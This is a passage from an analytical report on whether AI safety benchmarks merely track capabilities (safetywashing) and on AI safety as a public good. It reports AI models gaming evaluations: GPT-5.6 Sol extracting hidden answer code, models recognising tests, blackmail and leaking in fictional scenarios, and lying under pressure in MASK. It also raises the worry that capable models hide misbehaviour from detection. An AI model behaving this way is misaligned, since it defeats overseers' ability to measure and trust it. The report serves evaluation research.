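Most of the evidence so far comes from particular methods, such as RLHF and process supervision. Another approach is to compare many finished models and see whether those with better safety scores are just the more capable ones. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 because they were worried about safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety gains. For example, a company might announce progress on truthfulness because its new model repeats fewer misconceptions, when all it had done was make the model larger.

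Safetywashing can be unintentional. Ren and colleagues think companies sometimes do it to look responsible, and researchers sometimes do it to appeal to funders. But they think it also happens because people tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research.

### How the study works

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

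They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to one number for each model. The method finds the weights that make the models' totals vary as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

capabilities score of model *i* = *B*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *B*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ₁₂*w*₁₂

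With only two positively correlated benchmarks, each weight would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. The study's 26 chat models scored from −7.56, for the smallest version of Qwen 1.5, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

This single score captured about 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. If the benchmarks had been uncorrelated, it would have captured one-twelfth, or about 8%. The share was this high because the average correlation between any two benchmarks was 67.5%. When *b* benchmarks all have the same pairwise correlation *r*, the first component captures (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b* of the variance, which is about 70% for *b* = 12 and *r* = 0.675.

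The last step was to rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with every safety score arranged so that higher means safer. Ren and colleagues compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Five models might rank as follows.

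| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| *d*² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. The scale runs from −100% for opposite orders to 100% for identical orders.

Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same skills.

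### What the study found

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench | Answers that a language model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Correct judgements about everyday moral questions | 82.2% |
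| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Ethics | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, with enough information | Correct answers | 76.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer over a misconception | 81.2% |
| Robustness | ANLI | Correct answers to questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
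| Robustness | Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Misuse | WMDP, biology | Wrong answers to questions on hazardous biology | −87.5% |

The alignment benchmarks had almost the same correlations with estimated training computation, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena, so a developer could expect to improve on both by training a larger model. This is unsurprising, since both measure usefulness to the person asking, and people prefer answers from smarter models.

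On tests of ethics, more capable models were better at recognising what was right but tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may generally track capabilities more closely than tests of behaviour, but they advise researchers to check this for each test rather than assume it.

Reported results on the bias benchmark BBQ show how safetywashing can happen. BBQ contains questions about people from different social groups. The ambiguous questions are the real test of bias, and the questions with enough information to answer are included for comparison. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results from the comparison questions as a measure of safety.

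For calibration, the result depended on the formula. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy once reversed so that higher meant safer. Another measure, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score has two parts:

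Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that claims 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always claims to be certain and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 because it is more accurate.

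Robustness results also fell into two groups. Scores on older tests made of fixed, difficult examples tracked capabilities closely. For example, scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image models often get wrong, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Resistance to jailbreaks and to deliberately altered images was negatively correlated with capabilities, with correlations between −28% and −43%.

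### The limits of correlation as evidence

Ren and colleagues compared finished models, so their results can't show whether any particular piece of safety research raised capabilities. More computation could raise both safety and capabilities scores, and a company with a large budget could spend more on both kinds of work. A method can also improve a model's score on a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities, without adding much raw ability. RLHF, for example, made InstructGPT more useful, apparently without teaching it more.

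To check whether a safety method has a capabilities externality, a researcher has to apply it to a model and measure the safety and capabilities scores before and after. Ren and colleagues accept that keeping the model constant helps, but they don't expect others to do this once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on damaged images, for example, early measures adjusted for general accuracy, but later work dropped them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to remove the influence of capabilities, such as calibration error.

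The correlations also depend on how developers trained the models. The correlation between capabilities and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Base models have had little or no training to refuse, so the more capable ones may be better at doing what a harmful prompt asks. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation with capabilities was +30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. A benchmark that is hard to use for safetywashing today could become easier to use that way if training methods change, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations when they do.

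With only 26 models, small differences around the 40% threshold mean little. If the models were independent, a correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 70%. But eight of them were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The threshold also counts strong negative correlations as low. This makes sense for detecting safetywashing, because a developer can't improve its WMDP score by making a model more capable. But the biology score is still far from independent of capabilities. Its correlation with the capabilities score is −87.5%, so it tends to fall as capabilities rise.

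A low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Noise lowers measured correlations too. If only a quarter of the variance in a benchmark's scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 80% would appear as about 40%. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to choose benchmarks that were hard to use for safetywashing, and found that many correlated very weakly with one another. Three jailbreak tests were the exception. The others may measure separate aspects of safety, or some may not measure safety well.

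Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a case where the threshold would favour a worse measure. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide which were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

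F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Score for always answering "unsafe" | Score for always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Share of safe records recognised | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

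Only the second measure falls below the 40% threshold, and a model can get a perfect score on it by never labelling a record unsafe. Of the three, only balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, gives no advantage to a model that always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe". It is probably correlated with capabilities because recognising danger takes some understanding of what happened.

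A risk that falls as models improve may still deserve attention. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow, and leave the rest to general progress. This is sensible if that progress reduces the other problems soon enough and by enough. If a new model makes false claims in 1% of tasks instead of 2%, but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of false claims will be five times as high. To keep the number constant, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2%. A rank correlation can't show whether it will, because it reflects which model did better but not by how much.

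### Results from newer models

The models Ren and colleagues tested came out in 2024 or earlier, and all had published weights. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, covering 53 open and closed models and 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that didn't rank models reliably.

Their results partly support the earlier study. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capabilities than to one another, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was strongly negative. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

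They also confirmed the problem with BBQ, a bias test whose accuracy score was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

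Benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked models differently. The correlation between rankings on two refusal benchmarks, or on two bias benchmarks, was sometimes near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single safety score could go up or down depending on how many of each it included.

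Test format and scoring also affected the results. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Some of the correlations in the 2024 study may therefore reflect format. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA instead of choosing from a list, the correlation between truthfulness and capabilities fell from 81.2% to 32.8%. But a model can avoid false statements by giving uninformative answers, and when the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%.

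Wang and colleagues show that correlations from a small group of models can be misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed worse at resisting harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm (correlation −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. Llama 3.1 8B looked the safest of the 18 models and had one of the lowest scores on graduate-level science questions.

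The relationship between capabilities and misbehaviour also weakened as the sample grew. In fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. Among 40 models it was −0.16, though the difference could be due to chance. Within individual developers, the correlations averaged close to zero. After controlling for capabilities, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in rank on this test and more than half on a jailbreak test. These results are consistent with training choices mattering as well as capabilities, though each developer contributed only a few models.

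*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their Chatbot Arena ratings. It used the ratings to measure general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had treated the same ratings as an alignment benchmark. So researchers studying the relationship don't agree on whether some tests measure safety or capabilities.

Some researchers have tried to design benchmarks that separate safety from capabilities. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to make a false statement, then asked about the same fact neutrally to find out what they believed. The benchmark counts a model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, the correlation with training computation was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

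This is good evidence that greater knowledge doesn't make a model more honest. However, the negative figure may exaggerate the decline, because MASK doesn't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, and smaller models probably have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict.

### When cheating changes the capability score

Studies of this kind also assume that researchers can measure capabilities without first judging a model's behaviour. METR (2026) found in June that it couldn't do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

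GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
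|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI, it judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

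None of the scoring rules is guaranteed to show what a model could have done honestly. Suppose two models can solve the same 60 of 100 tasks. The first works honestly and scores 60%. The second cheats on 20 tasks it could have solved and on 10 it couldn't. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator discards those tasks. Although the models are equally capable, the second ranks above the first when cheating counts as success and below it under the other two rules.

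The way evaluators score cheating could create a correlation between good behaviour and capability where none exists. If they count cheating as failure, models that cheat will tend to look less capable, so the two will seem to go together. Counting it as success has the opposite effect.

Safety scores can depend on capabilities in a similar way. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A more capable model could therefore get a better safety score by hiding its misbehaviour better.

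## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

Benchmarks measure the safety of one model at a time. People who call AI safety a public good usually mean something broader, but they often don't say what. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage AI training data, states without qualification that the safety of AI systems is a public good. An early statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, calls AI safety a global public good and calls for advances in it to be shared widely.

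"AI safety" can mean at least five things, and only some of them pass both tests for a public good.

| Part | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone shut others out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public |
| Knowledge of how to make AI safe | No | Yes, by keeping it secret | Club while secret, public once published |
| Tools and tests | Usually not, but a test can wear out | Yes, by limiting access | Club or public |
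| Skilled people and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Safeguards in one company's product | No | Yes, but outsiders still get some of the protection | Club, with a public side effect |

If the risk of an AI catastrophe falls, it falls for everyone, including people who did nothing to reduce it. Other safety outcomes, such as more reliable accounting software, mainly benefit the firm that uses the software, and the firm can pay for it.

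Economists often treat knowledge as a public good, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists it alongside national defence and clean air. But a safety method that a developer keeps secret becomes public only when someone publishes it or others work it out for themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites both free-riding and the high upfront costs of research as reasons to suspect that exploratory safety research is undersupplied.

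Tests are less durable than other knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers game benchmarks and soon saturate them, and that some models recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 couldn't give reliable evidence of alignment because the model could recognise them as tests. Tests are also partly rival, because if one developer trains on a published test, it becomes less informative for everyone.

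The scarcity of people and chips also limits how much research more funding can produce. A government that doubles its spending on safety research won't get twice as much if there aren't enough people to hire.

Product safeguards are harder to classify. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) calls language models quasi-public goods, because one model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost while its owner decides who gets access. The same is true of the filters that Anthropic trained to block dangerous requests. Anthropic can refuse to share them with other developers, but if they stop someone from making a weapon, the potential victims benefit even if they aren't customers. How much they benefit depends on whether the attacker can use another company's model.

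### The Oxford and Carnegie study

Blomquist and colleagues examined the public-good claim in a March 2025 study from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Its 16 authors don't all agree with every point.

One way to divide AI safety is into three layers. The technical layer covers the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with testing tools and safety protocols. The knowledge layer covers scientific understanding of AI and its risks. The institutional layer covers rules, organisations and plans for responding to incidents. Much of this can be shared without losing value, but the expertise needed to use it is scarce and concentrated in a few places.

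The technical layer includes both an outcome (reliable systems) and the means of reaching it. This matters when Blomquist and colleagues discuss the entanglement of safety and capabilities, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". They sort safety work into two groups.

| Separable from capabilities | Tightly coupled with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory content | Technical alignment research that needs an advanced understanding of AI |
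| Protocols for testing safety properties | Evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident response plans and documentation standards | Reliability improvements that also raise performance |
| Tools for auditing and explaining AI behaviour | Scalable oversight |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

The lists are a reasonable starting point, but they are based on judgement rather than measurement, and some work fits on both. The study uses interpretability as its example of the paradox, yet it lists tools for explaining AI behaviour as separable. The induction-head research that influenced H3 suggests that a tool and the findings it produces can belong on different lists. A shutdown mechanism is easier to classify as separable, because it is hard to see how it would help anyone train a better model.

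Blomquist and colleagues argue that coupling can compromise the non-rivalry and non-excludability of particular safety measures when states are competing, but not necessarily those of the core public good. They are right about the core good, because a low risk of catastrophe benefits everyone however researchers achieve it.

A safety method that also improves capabilities is still non-rival, because a second developer can use it without taking it away from the first. The first developer does lose its lead, which is rival because two competitors can't both be ahead. Coupling therefore gives the owner of a method a stronger reason to keep it secret, though the owner could have done so anyway.

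The argument also concerns who is affected by the outcome, not how good the outcome is. If sharing a coupled method raised the risk of catastrophe, everyone would face the higher risk.

### What international statements mean by a public good

Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents released between July and September 2024. All four use the language of public goods, but they apply it to different things.

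| Document | What it treats as a public good | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Venice statement | Safety from catastrophic risks, including shared safety protocols and ways to verify them | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and research funds |
| Manhattan Declaration | Scientific understanding of AI, and beneficial AI itself | Inclusive scientific cooperation |
| *Governing AI for Humanity*, by a UN advisory body | Knowledge, standards and the capacity to use AI | A scientific panel, a standards exchange and a global fund |
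| *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a Chinese working report | Governance knowledge and capabilities | Coordination between governments and other organisations |

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, Venice, 2024) argues that the global nature of AI risks makes it necessary to recognise safety as a global public good. This is a good argument about safety as an outcome, because no country can opt out of a global catastrophe, but it doesn't show that safety research is already public. The signatories seem to accept this, since they ask states to "carve out" safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. Where safety and capabilities research are entangled, there may be no clear way to separate them.

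The 21 researchers and policy specialists who signed the Manhattan Declaration go further and want AI itself to become a global public good, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*. Wide access to AI could spread its benefits, but also some of the dangers that worried the scientists in Venice. The two aims don't strictly conflict, and Yoshua Bengio supported both documents, but someone could easily accept one aim and reject the other.

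The UN advisory body instead argues that countries should pool scientific knowledge because separate efforts are fragmented and repeat one another. This efficiency argument would hold even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe.

Governments did little to build on these statements at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, reports in *The Paris Summit* that the final declaration contained no substantial commitments on safety, and that even so, the United States and Britain rejected it.

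Casper and colleagues make a narrower claim, drafted with help from more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They argue that competitors can cooperate on some safety work, which they call "areas of mutual interest", with little disadvantage to themselves. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. Their examples in AI include some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require the work to be a pure public good. It also leaves out much of the entangled research, which rivals have more reason to keep from one another.

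### Three ways contributions add up

Knowing that something is a public good doesn't show how much each party has to contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for combining contributions. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the amounts that *n* parties contribute, the total available to everyone is

sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

weakest link: *X* = the smallest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ

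best shot: *X* = the largest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ

Suppose three developers contribute 5, 3 and 1 units of effort to safety. The resulting level of safety is 9 under the sum rule, 1 under weakest link and 5 under best shot. If the developer contributing 1 adds another 2, the level rises to 11 under the sum rule and 3 under weakest link, but stays at 5 under best shot. If the developer contributing 5 adds the 2 instead, it rises to 11 under the sum rule and 7 under best shot, but stays at 1 under weakest link.

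The economist Scott Barrett gives examples of all three in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the sum rule because it doesn't matter where they happen. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule because one country that still has it can reinfect the others. The polio vaccines were a best shot, developed in the United States with money from a charity and then used worldwide.

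The rules also create different incentives. Suppose each of five developers can pay 3 towards safety. Under the sum rule, each payment gives every developer a benefit of 2. Under the weakest-link rule, every developer gets a benefit of 10 if all five pay and nothing otherwise. Under the best-shot rule, every developer gets a benefit of 10 if at least one pays.

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
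|---|---|---|---|
| Result for each if all five pay | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Result for one that drops out while four pay | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Result for one that pays alone | −1 | −3 | 7 |

A developer that expects the others to contribute gains 1 by not contributing under the sum rule and 3 under best shot, but loses 7 under weakest link. This agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that underprovision is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the same order.

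Barrett considers some best-shot goods easy to supply because one payment is enough. In the example, a developer gains 7 by paying alone, so it should pay if nobody else will. If the discovery cost 12 instead of 3, it would be like the $10 million safety project, which was worth funding together but not alone.

Weakest-link goods have the opposite problem, because each member is willing to pay if everyone else does, but not if someone else is likely to drop out. A member may also be too poor to pay or not care enough about the result. Barrett reports that smallpox eradication nearly failed, even though it took only about $98 million in international assistance and produced benefits of about $1.35 billion a year.

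### Research, deployment and security

Fundamental safety research is mostly a best shot, because one team's discovery can be enough for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. But nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, so several attempts aren't necessarily wasteful. If five independent teams each have a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Routine research is closer to a sum, because ten teams looking for different faults in a model will usually find more faults than a single team would.

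Safety in deployment can follow either the sum rule or the weakest-link rule, depending on the harm. The total harm from chatbots' bad medical advice is the sum of the harm from each product, so a company that improves its own chatbot reduces the total. A person trying to build a weapon, however, needs only one sufficiently capable model that will help, so making the best-protected model even safer does little good if that person can use another.

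Protecting model weights from theft is also a weakest-link problem, at least among models capable of similar harm. If three developers hold equally dangerous models and only two have excellent security, a thief will target the third.

Casper and colleagues report that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. In those cases, somebody had already supplied the best shot, but a developer or user hadn't adopted it. They also estimate that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Anyone can modify such a model and remove many of its safeguards, so every copy adds a possible weak link.

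When prevention depends on the weakest link, each party has a reason to prepare for failure. Barrett expects countries threatened by bioterrorism to spend less on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. In AI safety, Casper and colleagues similarly made society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse a separate research priority in 2026, because prevention alone had proved insufficient.

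Some of what people want from AI safety fits none of the three rules. AI Impacts (2016) used a longer list by Barrett that includes "mutual restraint", a good that countries supply by not doing something. It classed the technical problem of making superintelligence safe as a single best effort, and preventing one country from seizing the benefits as mutual restraint. A shared pause in frontier development would also be mutual restraint, and a research discovery alone could not supply it.

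### How entanglement changes each rule

Under the sum rule, a safety project's side effects count in proportion to their size. A project that slightly reduces harm and barely raises capabilities can still be worthwhile. Other projects can make up for one that does slightly more harm than good.

A best-shot discovery has larger consequences because everyone can use it, including developers who want only its effect on capabilities. Suppose a published method adds 1 to a model's dangerous abilities and, if the developer adopts the whole method, adds 2 to the model's protection. The careless developer below adopts only the part that adds ability. The gap is dangerous ability minus protection.

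| Developer | Ability | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 → 11 | 9 → 11 | 1 → 0 |
| Average | 6 → 7 | 4 → 6 | 2 → 1 |
| Careless | 4 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 4 |

The gaps add up to 6 before publication and 5 afterwards, so the method reduces harm if total harm follows the sum rule. But the largest gap rises from 3 to 4, so the method increases harm if an attacker can choose the least protected model. Publication has spread a capability from a best-shot discovery to the weakest link, the careless developer. The effect of publication could be smaller than the table suggests, because that developer might have found the same improvement a few months later anyway.

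Entanglement can also help the weakest link. A careless developer is unlikely to adopt a safeguard that only adds to its costs, but it may adopt one that improves its product. For safeguards that every developer has to use, a negative alignment tax could therefore be more valuable than complete separation from capabilities. The danger in the table arises when a developer can use the useful part of a method without the safe part. If the two can't be separated, even the careless developer's protection rises to 3 and its gap falls to 2.

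### The objection from responsibility

Calling AI safety a public good can make it sound like everyone's job. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that it usually seems reasonable to hold leading developers and their host states responsible, and that the public-good label may weaken that responsibility. They cite similar criticism of climate agreements, which can assign the same responsibility to countries that contributed very unequally to the problem.

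A related objection to treating safety as a public good is that companies have a duty to prevent harm to others. Suppose a company's product will cause $20 million of harm to other people, and a $5 million safeguard would prevent it. On this view, the company should pay for the safeguard even though the public gets the $20 million benefit, just as a factory owner should pay to stop poisoning a river. Having the public pay would also make risky products cheaper to develop, which could encourage more of them.

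The usual reply is that the label "public good" describes who benefits and doesn't settle who should pay. Barrett calls pollution a public bad and notes that governments order companies to reduce it, usually without compensating them. Climate negotiators also adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives countries unequal duties for addressing a shared problem.

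The signatories of the IDAIS Venice statement likewise treat safety as an obligation for developers. They want developers of the most capable models to show that the models are safe before deploying them, with independent audits, and suggest giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like that of doctors and lawyers.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) accepts that safety research is a public good, but argues that making developers liable for harm would greatly simplify funding that research, because only the developers would have to organise themselves, rather than countless potential victims. The paper still recommends that the government add public money to the research that developers choose to fund.

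The objection still matters despite these replies, because a company asking for a subsidy can use the label "public good" to present its own obligations as a service to the public. The objection is strongest for safeguards in a company's own product, where it is clear who creates the risk and who could reduce it. It is weaker for basic research, because a company can meet its duty not to release a dangerous model by releasing nothing, so that duty doesn't oblige anyone to discover how to build a safe one.

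## Who has reason to pay for which safety research

A company may do safety research it has no duty to do if the research also earns it money. The economics of joint products explains when this private reward is enough to motivate the work. The theory usually treats the private by-product as harmless to everyone else, but gains in AI capabilities aren't always harmless.

### Why a private by-product helps

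When a country in a military alliance buys warships, it helps deter the members' common enemy. It can also use the ships to patrol its own coast, which its allies' ships wouldn't do. The economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed the standard model of such joint products in the 1980s.

Applied to AI, suppose one more unit of research costs *c*, gives the developer that pays for it a private benefit of *v*, and gives each of *n* developers, including the payer, a safety benefit of *s*. Both benefits shrink as developers do more research, so

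the payer stops when *v* + *s* = *c*

the group would prefer it to stop when *v* + *ns* = *c*

For a pure public good, *v* is zero and a developer may not pay for even the first unit. If the research also brings a private benefit, the developer does more of it, but still less than the group would like, because it ignores the (*n* − 1)*s* that its rivals would gain from another unit. The developer also has less reason to free-ride, because a rival's safety research can replace its own contribution to safety but not the better product that its own research would have brought.

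In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. Each developer in the $10 million safety project gained only $4 million, so none would pay for it alone. If one of them were large enough to gain $11 million, it would pay for the whole project and the other four would benefit for free.

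Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to states. A great power might set and enforce AI safety standards for its own benefit, keep its technological lead, and make other countries safer too. They warn that great powers acting separately could intensify the race between them, which would reduce the benefit to everyone.

### Three projects that cost the same

Suppose each of the five developers can now choose among three $10 million projects. Project A is the original safety project, perhaps a better way of filtering training data. Project B might train AI agents to stay within their instructions, which would prevent accidents and make the agents easier to sell. Project C might make agents more reliable on long tasks, which would prevent some mistakes but also make the agents better at carrying out attacks. The hazard is what that extra danger costs each developer, including the one that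 funds the project.

| Project | Safety benefit to each | Private return to payer | Hazard to each | Result for payer | Result for each of the others | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | −6 | +4 | +10 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| C | 1 | 13 | 3 | +1 | −2 | −7 |

A developer acting in its own interest skips A, the best project for the group, and is willing to do C, the worst. If it can staff only one project, it has no financial reason to prefer B to C, although B is worth 12 more to the group. If it does both B and C, the group loses 2. Doing A and B instead would gain the group 15.

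The private return leads a developer to fund B, which is useful, as the theory of joint products predicts, but it also leads a developer to fund C, which is harmful. A developer's willingness to pay for some safety research therefore doesn't show that the research is worth doing.

One remedy is to pay the developer when its research benefits the other four and charge it when the research harms them. It would receive 16 for A and 4 for B and owe 8 for C, so its result would equal the group's total. If it were charged only for the hazard, a developer funding B would owe 4 and lose 3 overall, so it would drop a project worth 5 to the group. Liability law could discourage useful research in this way if it made developers pay for the harm they cause others without crediting them for the harm they prevent.

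The table also assumes that the private return is new wealth, such as sales to customers who wouldn't otherwise have bought an agent. But a developer could earn the same return by taking customers from its rivals. If *b* is the safety benefit to each, *h* the hazard to each, *r* the private return and *t* the share of that return taken from rivals, then

total = *n*(*b* − *h*) + (1 − *t*)*r* − *c*

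For B, the total is 5 − 10*t*, which is zero when half of the return comes from rivals and −5 when all of it does. In the second case, each of the other developers gains 2 in safety but loses 1 to the hazard and 2.5 in business, leaving it 1.5 worse off. The developer that pays gains 1 in both cases, so its incentive is the same.

As in the original example, the total covers only the five developers. Customers who switch to a safer or more useful product presumably gain, so B could be good for society even when it is bad for the industry. Counting harm to the public would make C look even worse.

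### What developers publish

If private returns matter, we should expect developers to do more safety research on topics that also improve their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides some evidence that developers do this. The researchers collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic. They also considered how each topic might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

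| Topic | Papers | Expected effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Large, because models do what users ask |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows higher-stakes uses, sometimes with lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Possible lessons for improving capabilities |
| Power seeking | 3 | Possibly negative, because it may restrict what agents can do |
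| Honesty | 3 | Large, because users can rely on the answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning | 2 | Little, except that safer models can have more uses |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Valuable as agents begin to work with one another |

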